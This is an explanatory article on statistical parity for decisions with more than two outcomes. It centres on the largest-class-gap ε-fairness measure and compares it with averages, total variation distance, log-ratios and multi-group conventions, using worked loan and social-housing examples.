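# Statistical parity with more than two outcomes: the largest gap over classes and ε-fairness

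## Statistical parity for yes-or-no decisions

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is a criterion for judging whether a decision system treats groups of people alike. A system satisfies it if every group receives each outcome at the same rate. For example, if half of the men who apply for a loan get one, half of the women who apply must get one too. Researchers have applied the criterion to lending, hiring, university admission and advertising, mostly for yes-or-no decisions. A decision with more outcomes is harder to judge, because the groups can differ on each outcome and someone has to reduce these differences to one verdict. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, take the largest difference across outcomes and call a system ε-fair if that difference is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε (epsilon). Their measure extends a simpler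 one for yes-or-no decisions.

### The definition

A classifier is a rule that takes information about a person, such as income and past debts, and returns one of a fixed list of outcomes. Today it is usually a machine learning model that learned its rule from past cases, but a printed table of points is also a classifier. When there are only two outcomes, 1 usually stands for the favourable one (the loan, the interview, the place at university) and 0 for the other.

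A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. Data sets represent that characteristic with a column, which technical papers call the sensitive attribute. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, warn against treating the column and the legal category as the same thing, because the column may be missing or may contain only a guess or a stand-in for the characteristic.

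The outcome rate is the share of a group's members who receive a given outcome. The denominator is the number of group members subject to the decision, such as all those who applied, not the number of approvals or the group's population in the country.

Statistical parity for a yes-or-no decision means that the rate of the favourable outcome is the same in both groups:

P(decision = 1 | group A) = P(decision = 1 | group B)

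The left side is the probability of a yes, given that the person belongs to group A. With three or more groups, the equation has to hold for every pair of them. The decision is then statistically independent of group membership, which means that knowing an applicant's group does not help anyone guess the decision. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) lists demographic parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking as other names for this condition.

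### A loan example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and that the bank's classifier decides as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 300 | 140 |
| Refused | 300 | 260 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 35% |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 65% |

The bank does not satisfy statistical parity. Two common measures of the violation are the rate difference, 50% − 35% = 15 percentage points, and the rate ratio, 35 / 50 = 0.70. Under exact parity, the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

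The worst of several banks by difference may not be the worst by ratio. A stricter bank that approves 5% of group A and 3.5% of group B has the same ratio as the bank in the table, 0.70, but a difference of only 1.5 points. A lenient bank that approves 95% and 80% has the same difference as the bank in the table, 15 points, but a ratio of 0.84. The difference is how many people per hundred in one group would need a different decision for that group's approval rate to match the other's, while the ratio is one group's chance of approval relative to the other's.

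The same failure appears in who was approved and who was refused. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants, but 32% of the approvals (140 of 440) and 46% of the refusals (260 of 560). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines statistical parity in these terms, saying that the people who receive a positive classification, or a negative one, should have the same demographics as the whole population. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same condition as equal rates. If both groups had an approval rate of 44%, group B would receive 176 of the 440 approvals, or 40%, the same as its share of the applicants.

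Statistical parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. The bank could approve 60 more people from group B, bringing both groups to 50%, or 90 fewer from group A, bringing both to 35%. It could also keep its total of 440 loans and move 36 of them from group A to group B. These policies all give a difference of zero, as does refusing all 1,000 applicants, but they affect applicants very differently.

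### Why one gap is enough

A full comparison of the two groups would cover refusals as well as approvals. With two outcomes the second comparison adds nothing, because everyone whom the bank does not approve it refuses. The refusal rate in each group is therefore 1 minus the approval rate, and the gap in refusals follows by subtraction:

P(decision = 0 | A) − P(decision = 0 | B)
= [1 − P(decision = 1 | A)] − [1 − P(decision = 1 | B)]
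= −[P(decision = 1 | A) − P(decision = 1 | B)]

The refusal gap is the approval gap with its sign reversed. In the table, the refusal gap is 50% − 65% = −15 points. Grazioso and colleagues give their own loan example, in which equal approval rates for men and women also make the refusal rates equal. Denis and colleagues use the same fact when they apply their general method to two outcomes, so they need only one condition on the rates instead of two.

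Counting refusals instead of approvals changes only the sign of a rate difference, but it does not simply invert a ratio. The bank's ratio is 0.70 for approvals and 65 / 50 = 1.30 for refusals, whereas the reciprocal of 0.70 is about 1.43. The mismatch is much larger when approvals are rare. A bank that approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B has an approval ratio of 0.50, which looks like a large disparity, and a refusal ratio of 99 / 98, or about 1.01, which looks like almost none. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to state which outcome it counts.

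### What goes into the measure and what stays out

To compute either number, an auditor needs only each applicant's group and decision. The calculation doesn't use the true label, which is what the classifier is trying to predict. For a loan, the true label is whether the applicant would repay.

Statistical parity can be measured without knowing the true outcomes, which helps when they are missing or unreliable. The bank will eventually learn which of its 440 borrowers repay, but never whether the 560 people it turned away would have done so. In other cases the labels exist but are unreliable, for example where "good employee" means a high rating from a manager who disliked hiring women. Grazioso and colleagues consider the criterion suitable for both situations. The drawback is that the measure cannot distinguish good decisions from bad ones. If the bank replaced its 140 approved applicants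 in group B with 140 others from that group who are sure to default, the difference and the ratio would stay the same.

The definition of statistical parity also leaves out the classifier's inputs, so it differs from requiring a decision-maker to ignore group membership. Del Barrio and colleagues treat that requirement as a separate condition, under which two people with the same features but from different groups have the same probability of a yes. A bank that approves everyone above a certain income, regardless of group, meets this condition but fails statistical parity if a larger share of group A than of group B earns that much. Setting a lower income threshold for group B may equalise the approval rates, but it treats two people with the same income differently. Deleting the group column from the data does not guarantee equal rates, because other columns, such as an address, often carry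 much of the same information.

### Equal errors and equal reliability

Statistical parity belongs to the first of three families of group criteria, called independence, separation and sufficiency. Separation means that error rates are equal across groups, so the bank's approval rate among applicants who would repay is the same in every group, as is its approval rate among those who would default. Sufficiency means that a decision is equally reliable for every group, so the share of approved applicants who repay is the same in every group, as is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

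Separation and sufficiency both need true labels, and both can conflict with parity. Suppose 300 people in group A and 140 in group B would repay. These shares, 50% and 35%, are the groups' base rates. A bank with perfect foresight would approve those 440 people and nobody else. It would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but it would miss statistical parity by the same 15 points as before. Critics of parity count this against it, while its defenders reply that past injustice may have produced the base rates.

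### Where the idea came from

The idea of equal outcome rates is older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the mathematics of group fairness to the United States in the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the public began to ask whether tests for jobs and university places discriminated on grounds the Act had outlawed. In 1971 Richard Darlington compared four criteria, writing each as a condition on the correlation between a test score and a demographic variable. The fourth required the correlation to be zero, and Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise it as today's demographic parity. For test scores in general, zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, since two groups can have the same average score and very different spreads. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the two conditions are equivalent, because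 the covariance between group and decision is the rate difference multiplied by both groups' shares of the population, which is zero exactly when the rates are equal.

The other two families date from the same decade. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that a fair test should select the same share of the candidates who would succeed in each group, which is one half of separation. That year, Robert Linn described but did not recommend equal predictive value, which belongs to sufficiency. Regulators were also comparing selection rates by then. California's fair employment commission was using an early form of the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold for the ratio of the rates, in 1971. Research on test fairness stopped rather abruptly after 1976. In 2001, Cole called its results disappointing because nobody had found a statistic that could settle whether a test was fair.

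Computer scientists took up the question again about thirty years later, at first with little reference to the testing literature. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders and colleagues (2009) observed that a classifier trained on data with undesirable dependencies will reproduce them in its predictions. They sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, such as sex, and offered two solutions. Denis and colleagues cite this work as the source of the constraint they extend.

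Dwork and colleagues formally defined "statistical parity" in a paper that circulated in 2011 and appeared at a conference in 2012. According to del Barrio and colleagues, this was the first formal definition under that name. It also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. A classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the distance between the two groups' distributions of outcomes is at most ε, so the probability of any outcome, or set of outcomes, differs between the groups by at most ε. Dwork and colleagues did not consider parity a sufficient test of fairness, and they gave several examples of blatantly unfair treatment that satisfies it.

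### Decisions that are not yes-or-no

Many decisions have more than two possible results. Grazioso and colleagues give three examples. A bank may assign each customer a micro-loan, standard credit or a premium line. A hospital's triage system labels patients routine, urgent or emergency, and a university may want to predict whether a student will drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. Denis and colleagues cite a hiring tool that rated candidates from one to five stars and favoured men for software development and other technical posts.

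With more than two outcomes, the gap for one outcome no longer determines the gaps for the others. For example, suppose a bank refuses half of the applicants in each group. In group A, 40% receive the premium line and 10% a micro-loan; in group B, 10% receive the premium line and 40% a micro-loan. An auditor who compares only approvals with refusals finds no gap, because both groups have a 50% approval rate, although applicants from group A are four times as likely to get the premium line.

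## From two outcomes to many: the largest gap over classes

The bank in the last example has three outcomes, and only its refusal rates are the same for both groups. Subtracting group B's rates from group A's gives gaps of 0 percentage points for refusal, −30 for the micro-loan and +30 for the premium line. Denis and colleagues reduce such gaps to one number by dropping the signs and keeping the largest, which here is 30 points, or 0.30.

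### The definition

Suppose a decision has K possible results, numbered 1 to K, and each person receives exactly one of them. Each result is an outcome class. Write g for the classifier and S for the person's group, with S = 1 for one group and S = −1 for the other. Denis and colleagues define the unfairness of g as

U(g) = max over k of |P(g = k | S = 1) − P(g = k | S = −1)|

The difference between the bars is the class gap for class k, and U(g) is the largest class gap. A classifier is ε-fair if U(g) ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance someone has to choose. If ε = 0, every class gap must be zero, and Denis and colleagues call such a classifier exactly fair.

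The probabilities are conditioned only on the group. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes the same index but also conditions on the true label, Y = 1. That would be a different measure, because it would compare only people who truly belong to class 1. It would therefore need labels and fall under separation. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) keeps the original formula but writes the tolerance as ρ and calls the condition ρ-demographic parity.

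Definitions also differ on whether a score equal to ε passes. Denis and colleagues accept it, but Grazioso and colleagues call a model fair enough only if it scores below ε. Under that strict version, no classifier can pass at ε = 0, because no score is negative.

### Two housing tools

Suppose two tools sort applicants for social housing into four classes: refusal, waiting list, temporary place and permanent place. The applicants are 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. Both tools assign group A to the four classes at the same rates, so they differ only in their rates for group B.

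| | Refusal | Waiting list | Temporary place | Permanent place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both tools | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group B, Tool 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Group B, Tool 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

To score Tool 1, an auditor calculates the gap for each of the four classes, drops the signs and takes the largest. For example, the tool refuses 180 of the 600 applicants in group A and 160 of the 400 in group B. The refusal rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the class gap is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

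| Class gap (A minus B) | Refusal | Waiting list | Temporary place | Permanent place | Largest class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tool 2 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.15 |

At a tolerance of 0.12, only Tool 1 is ε-fair. At 0.20 both tools are, and at 0.05 neither is. Tool 1 is fairer by this measure whatever the tolerance, even though it misses parity on all four outcomes and Tool 2 misses it on only two.

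### Properties of the largest gap

The class gaps of a tool always add up to zero. Everyone receives exactly one outcome, so each group's rates sum to 1, and the gaps sum to 1 − 1 = 0. A group with a lower rate of one outcome must therefore have a higher rate of at least one other. In Tool 2, group B's rate is 15 points lower for permanent places and 15 points higher for refusals.

With three classes, this makes the largest gap equal to the other two combined. For example, Grazioso and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, to sort people in a standard census data set into three classes by income and education. The gaps between men and women were 0.0487 for low income with low education, 0.3228 for low income with high education, and 0.2741 for high income. The first and last gaps add up to the second, so one sex had the higher rate in the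 class with low income and high education, and the other sex had the higher rate in both remaining classes. We can't tell from the absolute values which sex was which. With four classes, the equality no longer has to hold. In Tool 1, the largest gap is 0.10 and the other three add up to 0.30.

The gaps between two groups must add up to zero when each person receives exactly one class. *Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) applies the largest gap to classifiers that return a set of classes for each person, such as a shortlist of two possible diagnoses. A group's rates then add up to the average number of classes per person. If that average is 1.6 in group A and 1.3 in group B, the gaps add up to 0.3, and group A can have the higher rate for every class.

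For a yes-or-no decision, U(g) is the size of the rate difference, so the bank that approved 50% of group A and 35% of group B scores 0.15.

A score of zero means that the decision is independent of the group, because if the largest gap is zero, each outcome has the same probability in both groups. A score of 1 means that there is an outcome that everybody in one group receives and nobody in the other does. Between these extremes, the score limits the gap for each class separately, but the gap for several classes taken together can be larger. The total variation distance, a stricter measure, limits that combined gap as well.

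Swapping the groups or the outcomes doesn't change the score. If Tool 2 gave group A's rates to group B and group B's rates to group A, the score would still be 0.15. If it instead gave permanent places to everyone it now refuses, and refused everyone who now gets a permanent place, 45% of group B would have permanent places, against 30% of group A, and the score would again be 0.15. Nobody can tell from the score alone which group gains, or whether the gap concerns homes or something trivial, so an auditor who reports U(g) needs to report the signed gaps with it.

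### More than two groups

The formula above compares two groups. Denis and colleagues extended their method to attributes with more than two groups in the journal version of their paper, *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (2024). With three or more groups, researchers use three conventions for which quantities to subtract.

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, compare every pair of groups and take the largest difference over all pairs and all classes, as do Cohen and colleagues and Grazioso and colleagues. For each class, the largest difference is the highest group rate minus the lowest, so the score is the largest of these ranges and can be computed without comparing every pair.

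*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each group with everyone outside it. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with the rate among all applicants, including the group itself. Zhang and colleagues present their definition as following earlier work, including that of Xian and colleagues, whose formula instead compares pairs of groups. So you can't tell from the name "demographic parity" which comparison a paper uses.

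A simple equation links the gap to the rest with the gap to the overall rate. Let π be a group's share of the applicants, r its rate for some class, and q the rate among everyone else. The overall rate is the weighted average πr + (1 − π)q, so

r − [πr + (1 − π)q] = (1 − π)(r − q)

The gap between a group's rate and the overall rate equals the gap between the group's rate and everyone else's, multiplied by 1 minus the group's share of the applicants. The two gaps are almost the same for a group that makes up 5% of the applicants. If the group makes up 80%, the gap to the overall rate is only a fifth of the gap to everyone else's, because the group is mostly being compared with itself.

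The choice of comparison matters even with two groups. Comparing each group with the rest gives the same score as comparing pairs, because everyone outside group A is in group B. Comparing each group with the overall rate gives a lower score. Group B makes up 40% of the housing applicants, so its gap from the overall rate is only 0.6 times its gap from group A, and Tool 2 scores 0.09 instead of 0.15. At a tolerance of 0.10, Tool 2 fails when the groups are compared with each other but passes when they are compared with the overall rate.

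With three groups, all three conventions can give different results. Suppose 1,000 people from a group C also apply, and Tool 2 refuses 40% of them, puts 30% on the waiting list, and gives 20% a temporary place and 10% a permanent one. The rates for permanent places are then as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Permanent places | 120 | 20 | 100 |
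| Rate | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Gap to the rest | +0.114 | −0.088 | −0.040 |
| Gap to the overall rate (0.120) | +0.080 | −0.070 | −0.020 |

The gaps for refusal are the same with the signs reversed, and the other two classes have no gaps. Tool 2 therefore scores 0.15 by pairs, 0.114 against the rest and 0.08 against the overall rate. It fails only the pairwise comparison at a tolerance of 0.12, and passes only the comparison with the overall rate at a tolerance of 0.10.

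These scores always fall in this order, apart from ties. The rate among the rest is an average of the other groups' rates, so it cannot be further from a group's own rate than the most distant of them is. The score against the rest therefore cannot exceed the score by pairs. A group's gap from the overall rate is its gap from the rest multiplied by 1 − π, so the score against the overall rate is the lowest. The score by pairs is at most twice the score against the overall rate. For example, if no group is more than 0.08 from the overall rate, no two groups are more than 0.16 apart. So if one score is zero, all three are. Cohen and colleagues can therefore consistently define exact parity by comparing each group with the overall rate and measure violations by pairs.

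Only the comparison by pairs does not depend on how many people apply from each group. If 9,000 people from group C applied instead of 1,000 and Tool 2 kept every group's rates the same, the score by pairs would stay at 0.15. The score against the rest would fall from 0.114 to 0.102, and the score against the overall rate would rise from 0.080 to 0.096. An office that tracked either of the last two scores over several years could see it change even though the tool treated every group exactly as before.

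Yaghini and colleagues tried all three conventions before they chose one. Their system declines to answer some queries to keep the gaps within the limit, so a stricter convention leaves more queries unanswered. They generated 2,000 artificial records with two classes and three groups, and the share of each group in the first class ranged from 53% to 64%. The system answered 1,661 queries when it compared pairs of groups and 1,832 when it compared each group with the overall rate. They report a total of 1,772 for the comparison of each group with the rest, although the counts in their table add up to 1,722. Both totals fall between 1,661 and 1,832, as the inequalities imply.

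They chose the comparison with the rest as a compromise between a constraint that made the system reject most queries and one that barely applied. They also objected that a very large group has too much influence on the overall rate. The objection is sound, but a large group has much the same influence on the rate for "the rest" when a small group is compared with it. Answering more queries makes their system more useful, but that doesn't help decide which comparison is right for the people it sorts.

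Their condition also lacks the absolute value. As printed, it requires each group's rate minus the rate of the rest to be at most the tolerance, which limits only how far a group can be ahead. With two groups this is harmless, because one group's shortfall is the other's lead. With three or more groups and three or more classes, a large shortfall can go undetected. Suppose a small group makes up a tenth of the applicants, and two larger groups of equal size have identical rates. The small group is 0.15 behind the others on permanent places and 0.05 ahead on each of the other three outcomes. The largest lead is 0.05, so the tool passes at a tolerance of 0.10. With absolute values, the largest gap is 0.15 and the tool fails.

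The score also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose there are four equally large groups of applicants, and a tool gives permanent places to 40% of the male citizens, 40% of the female non-citizens and nobody else. Men, women, citizens and non-citizens all have a rate of 20%, so an audit of sex or citizenship alone would show no gap. Comparing the four groups by pairs gives 0.40. Dentcheva and Tian warn of this problem, and Grazioso and colleagues address it by crossing all the attributes before computing the score. Splitting groups in this way can raise the score by pairs but never lower it, because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate as high or higher and at least one has a rate as low or lower.

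### Why the maximum?

Denis and colleagues note that one could add up the absolute gaps instead of taking the largest, and that both measures have advantages. They prefer the largest gap because it makes fairness easier to evaluate in empirical studies.

Using the maximum instead of the sum hardly simplifies the arithmetic, since both need the same K gaps, but the result is easier to interpret. Tool 2's score of 0.15 is the difference between two rates for permanent places, 20% and 5%. A sum of gaps corresponds to no single outcome and can be as high as 2. Limiting the maximum also limits each class separately, because U(g) ≤ ε holds exactly when every class gap is at most ε. This later gives the optimal classifier a separate correction for each class. With a limit on the sum, whether a gap of 0.08 in refusals is acceptable would depend on all the other gaps.

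These are good reasons for a researcher who has to compare many models, but they do not show that the largest gap is the one that matters most to applicants. The score depends only on the largest gap. Suppose the housing office changed Tool 2 so that 60 of the 80 people in group B with a temporary place went to the waiting list instead. Group B would lose three quarters of its temporary places, and the gaps for those two outcomes would rise from zero to 0.15, but the score would stay the same.

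Grazioso and colleagues give a moral reason for using the maximum. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Comparing two tools by this principle means asking how well the worst-off group fares under each. A class gap measures the distance between groups rather than how well the worst-off group fares, so one can improve while the other worsens.

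Suppose the office brought group A down to group B's rates under Tool 1. In group A, 60 people would lose a temporary place and another 60 a permanent one. The largest gap would fall from 0.10 to zero without helping anyone in group B. Now suppose the city builds more flats. Permanent places rise from 20% to 40% in group A and from 10% to 15% in group B, and refusals fall by the same amounts. Group B is better off, but the largest gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.25. If no workable plan would do more for group B, Rawls's principle favours the expansion, even though it scores worse on the largest gap.

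The choice between Tool 1 and Tool 2 raises a further difficulty. Group B is the worse-off group under both, and group A gets the same from both, so a follower of Rawls would simply pick the tool that is better for group B. Tool 1 gives 10% of group B a permanent place and Tool 2 only 5%. But Tool 2 houses 25% of the group in one way or another, and Tool 1 only 20%. To decide, one has to put values on the outcomes. Let a refusal be worth 0 and a permanent place 1, and let w and t be the values of the waiting list and a temporary place. The average value for a member of group B is

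Tool 1: 0.40w + 0.10t + 0.10
Tool 2: 0.30w + 0.20t + 0.05

Tool 2 does better when t − w is greater than 0.5, meaning that a move from the waiting list to a temporary place is worth more than half as much as a permanent home. A family sleeping in a car might well value the move that much. The largest class gap favours Tool 1 whatever the values are, because it is calculated without them.

The appeal to Rawls works better for a yes-or-no decision with a fixed number of favourable outcomes. When the bank with 440 loans moves 36 of them from group A to group B, the gap closes and group B, which had the lower approval rate, gets more loans. If there are several outcomes of different worth, or the number of favourable outcomes can change, a smaller gap doesn't guarantee that the worst-off do better.

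A more modest argument for the maximum still holds despite these objections. If a tool is ε-fair, no outcome has a gap larger than ε, whereas an average can be small even when one outcome has a severe disparity. The maximum therefore protects against extreme gaps in either direction, including those that favour the worse-off group. Grazioso and colleagues list their use of only the maximum as a limitation and plan to add other ways of combining the gaps.

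## Averages, sums, ratios and ordered outcomes: other ways to combine the gaps

Tool 1 is fairer than Tool 2 when measured by the largest class gap, but some other ways of combining the same rates reverse that order. The table compares seven measures, starting with the largest class gap. The last two assume that the outcomes are ordered from worst to best: refusal, waiting list, temporary place, permanent place.

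| Measure | Calculation | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Fairer tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class gap | Largest absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.15 | Tool 1 |
| Mean gap | Sum of the absolute gaps, divided by the number of classes | 0.10 | 0.075 | Tool 2 |
| Root mean square | Square root of the average squared gap | 0.10 | 0.106 | Tool 1 |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute gaps | 0.20 | 0.15 | Tool 2 |
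| Largest log-ratio | Natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the groups' rates for a class | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | Tool 1 |
| Largest cumulative gap | Largest gap in the share of people at or below an outcome | 0.20 | 0.15 | Tool 2 |
| Average shift in rank | Steps per person needed to give group B the same rates as group A | 0.40 | 0.45 | Tool 1 |

Tool 1 is fairer by four measures and Tool 2 by three, but that count is not a reason to prefer Tool 1, because some of the measures are closely related. For example, the mean gap is the total variation distance multiplied by 2/K, so the two always rank tools with the same number of outcomes in the same order. For a yes-or-no decision, every measure in the table except the log-ratio equals the ordinary rate difference, so those measures can differ only when there are three or more outcomes.

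### Averages

The absolute gaps add up to 0.40 for Tool 1 and 0.30 for Tool 2, so the mean gaps over the four outcomes are 0.10 and 0.075. The mean includes every outcome, so it reflects the small disparities that Tool 1 has throughout. But outcomes without a gap also lower the mean, which can obscure a large gap elsewhere. Tool 2 has a low mean because the groups' rates are equal for the waiting list and the temporary places, but this doesn't help the people in group B who miss out on a permanent home.

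The mean also depends on how many outcomes the list has. Suppose the housing office adds four administrative outcomes, such as "duplicate application", that almost nobody receives. Tool 2's absolute gaps still add up to about 0.30, but the auditor now divides by eight, so the mean falls to about 0.0375. With a limit of 0.05 on the mean, the tool would go from failing to passing, although almost the same people get housing. The largest gap and the total variation distance would hardly change.

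This effect can be extreme when there are many outcomes. The absolute gaps add up to at most 2, so with K outcomes their mean is at most 2/K. With 20 outcomes, even a tool that never gave members of different groups the same outcome would have a mean gap of only 0.10. Readers can therefore learn little from a limit on the mean unless they know the number of outcomes.

The root mean square gives large gaps more weight by squaring them before averaging. For Tool 2, the average squared gap is (0.15² + 0 + 0 + 0.15²) / 4 = 0.01125, and its square root is 0.106. Tool 1's gaps are all the same size, so its score stays at 0.10. Nearly empty classes lower this measure too, but less steeply. Adding the four administrative outcomes would lower Tool 2's score from 0.106 to about 0.075.

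Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, place these measures in one family, the generalised means. To compute one, an auditor raises each absolute gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The ordinary mean has p = 1 and the root mean square has p = 2. As p grows, large gaps count for more and the result approaches the maximum. Tool 1 scores 0.10 at every power. Tool 2 scores 0.15 × 2^(−1/p), which rises from 0.075 at p = 1 towards 0.15 and passes 0.10 at a power of about 1.7. So Tool 2 is fairer at p = 1.5 but Tool 1 is fairer at p = 2, and nothing about housing makes either power more suitable.

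One variant of the root mean square depends on the order of the classes. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) averages over K − 1 classes and leaves out the last one. It compares average predicted probabilities rather than shares of decisions, but the formula works for both. The gaps add up to zero, so the last gap can be calculated from the others, but leaving it out changes the score. If permanent places come last, Tool 2 scores 0.087 and is fairer than Tool 1, which scores 0.10. If the waiting list comes last, Tool 2 scores 0.122 and is less fair. The problem did not arise in the paper's experiments on real data, because both data sets had only two outcomes. Averaging over all K classes makes the order irrelevant and still gives the ordinary rate difference when K = 2.

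### Total variation distance

Write d₁, …, d_K for the signed class gaps. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_K|)

The gaps add up to zero, so the positive gaps have the same total size as the negative ones. Half the sum of the absolute gaps is therefore the sum of the positive gaps. In Tool 1, group A is ahead by 0.10 on temporary places and by 0.10 on permanent ones, so this sum is 0.20.

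The same number is the largest gap for any set of outcomes taken together. An auditor can find that set by collecting every outcome for which group A has the higher rate. Tool 1 gives a place of some kind to 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and no other set of outcomes has a wider gap. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) defines the distance this way and uses it to express parity as indistinguishability. This means that an observer who sees only the distribution of outcomes should hardly be able to tell which group produced it.

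The total variation distance (TV) is the smallest share of group B whose outcomes would have to change for the group to have the same rates as group A, which is 80 of the 400 people under Tool 1 and 60 under Tool 2. It also measures how much a decision reveals about a person's group. Suppose someone chooses a group by tossing a fair coin, picks a member at random and discloses only the decision. The best possible guess at the group is right with probability (1 + TV) / 2, which is 60% for Tool 1 and 57.5% for Tool 2.

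With two or three outcomes, the largest class gap equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gap sizes. With two outcomes, both gaps have the same size, so half their sum is the size of either one. With three, the largest gap is the same size as the other two combined, so it is also half the total.

With four or more outcomes, the distance can be larger. It can never be smaller than the largest class gap, because every gap is part of either the positive total or the negative total, and both totals equal the distance. Let M be the largest class gap, and suppose that p gaps are positive and n are negative. The positive total is at most p × M and the negative total is at most n × M, so the distance cannot exceed either. The smaller of p and n is at most K/2, rounded down, which gives

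M ≤ TV ≤ floor(K/2) × M

Tool 1 reaches the upper limit because two of its four gaps are +0.10 and two are −0.10, which makes the distance 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. With an odd number of outcomes, a tool reaches the limit if one class has no gap and the other gaps are equal in size, half of them positive and half negative.

The difference matters most for decisions with many outcomes. Suppose a tool sorts people into ten classes, spreading group A evenly over the five best and group B evenly over the five worst. Each group has a rate of 20% in five classes and zero in the other five, so every class gap is 0.20. The tool is ε-fair by the largest class gap at a tolerance of 0.20, although no member of group B gets one of the five best outcomes. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

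Parity "up to bias ε", as Dwork and colleagues define it, limits the total variation distance, so it is stricter than ε-fairness at the same ε. With a tolerance of 0.12, Tool 1 is ε-fair but does not satisfy parity up to bias 0.12. An office with four outcomes that wanted to guarantee a distance of at most 0.12 by limiting the largest class gap would have to set that limit at 0.06. This would reject some tools whose distance is below 0.12, such as one with gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 in two classes and no gap in the other two.

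### Ratios and rare outcomes

The measures discussed so far all use differences, and the difference between two small rates is always small. Suppose a version of the housing tool can also refer applicants to fraud investigators. Out of 10,000 applicants in each group, it refers 10 from group A and 100 from group B. The rates are 0.1% and 1.0%, so the class gap is 0.009. If no other class has a larger gap, the tool passes at a tolerance of 0.01, even though applicants from group B are ten times as likely to be referred.

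If at most 1% of each group receives an outcome, the gap for that outcome cannot exceed 0.01, even if nobody in group A receives it. The mean, the root mean square and the total variation distance also understate disparities in rare outcomes. But some of the most serious decisions are rare, such as removing a child from a family or reporting someone to the police.

A ratio reveals the disparity. Dwork and colleagues use a distance based on ratios alongside total variation, and call it the relative ℓ∞ metric. For groups A and B, it is

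D∞ = max over k of ln max{ P(k | A) / P(k | B), P(k | B) / P(k | A) }

For each outcome, the calculation divides the higher rate by the lower one and takes the logarithm, so equal rates give zero. The score is the largest of these results. In the fraud example it is at least ln 10, or about 2.30. For Tool 1 it is ln 2, because group A gets temporary and permanent places at twice group B's rate. For Tool 2 it is ln 4, because of the permanent places alone.

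Dwork and colleagues wanted these distances mainly for a condition on individuals rather than groups. It requires that the distance between two people's outcome probabilities not exceed a measure of how different the two people are for the task. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this measure must be scaled to put very different people close to 1 apart. The log-ratio has no upper limit, so the measure used with it can put two people far more than 1 apart, and the condition then hardly restricts how differently the system treats them. The log-ratio also links fairness to differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. That standard limits the ratio by which the probability of any published result can change when one person's record changes.

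The two distances satisfy

TV ≤ 1 − e^(−D∞) ≤ D∞

so a small log-ratio guarantees a small total variation distance. The reverse is not true. If the fraud tool's only other gap is 0.009 in the opposite direction, for refusals, the total variation distance is 0.009 while the log-ratio is 2.30.

Rare outcomes also undermine a statement by Dwork and colleagues. They write that if a system satisfies parity up to bias ε, the two groups' shares of the people who receive any given set of outcomes differ by at most ε. In the fraud example, ε is 0.009 and the groups are equally large, but group B makes up 100 of the 110 people referred. The shares are therefore 91% and 9%, a difference of 82 percentage points. The statement is correct for exact parity when the groups are equally large, but a small positive ε doesn't guarantee that an outcome reveals little about a person's group.

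Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, turn the log-ratio into a criterion for groups. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

Differential fairness is presented as an extension of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. It covers every outcome rather than only the favourable one, and it replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, and both housing tools are far above that, at 0.69 and 1.39. Here ε limits the logarithm of a ratio, so it has a different meaning than in ε-fairness. An ε of 0.10 allows one group's rate to be up to about 10.5% higher than another's, whether the rates are near 50% or near 0.1%.

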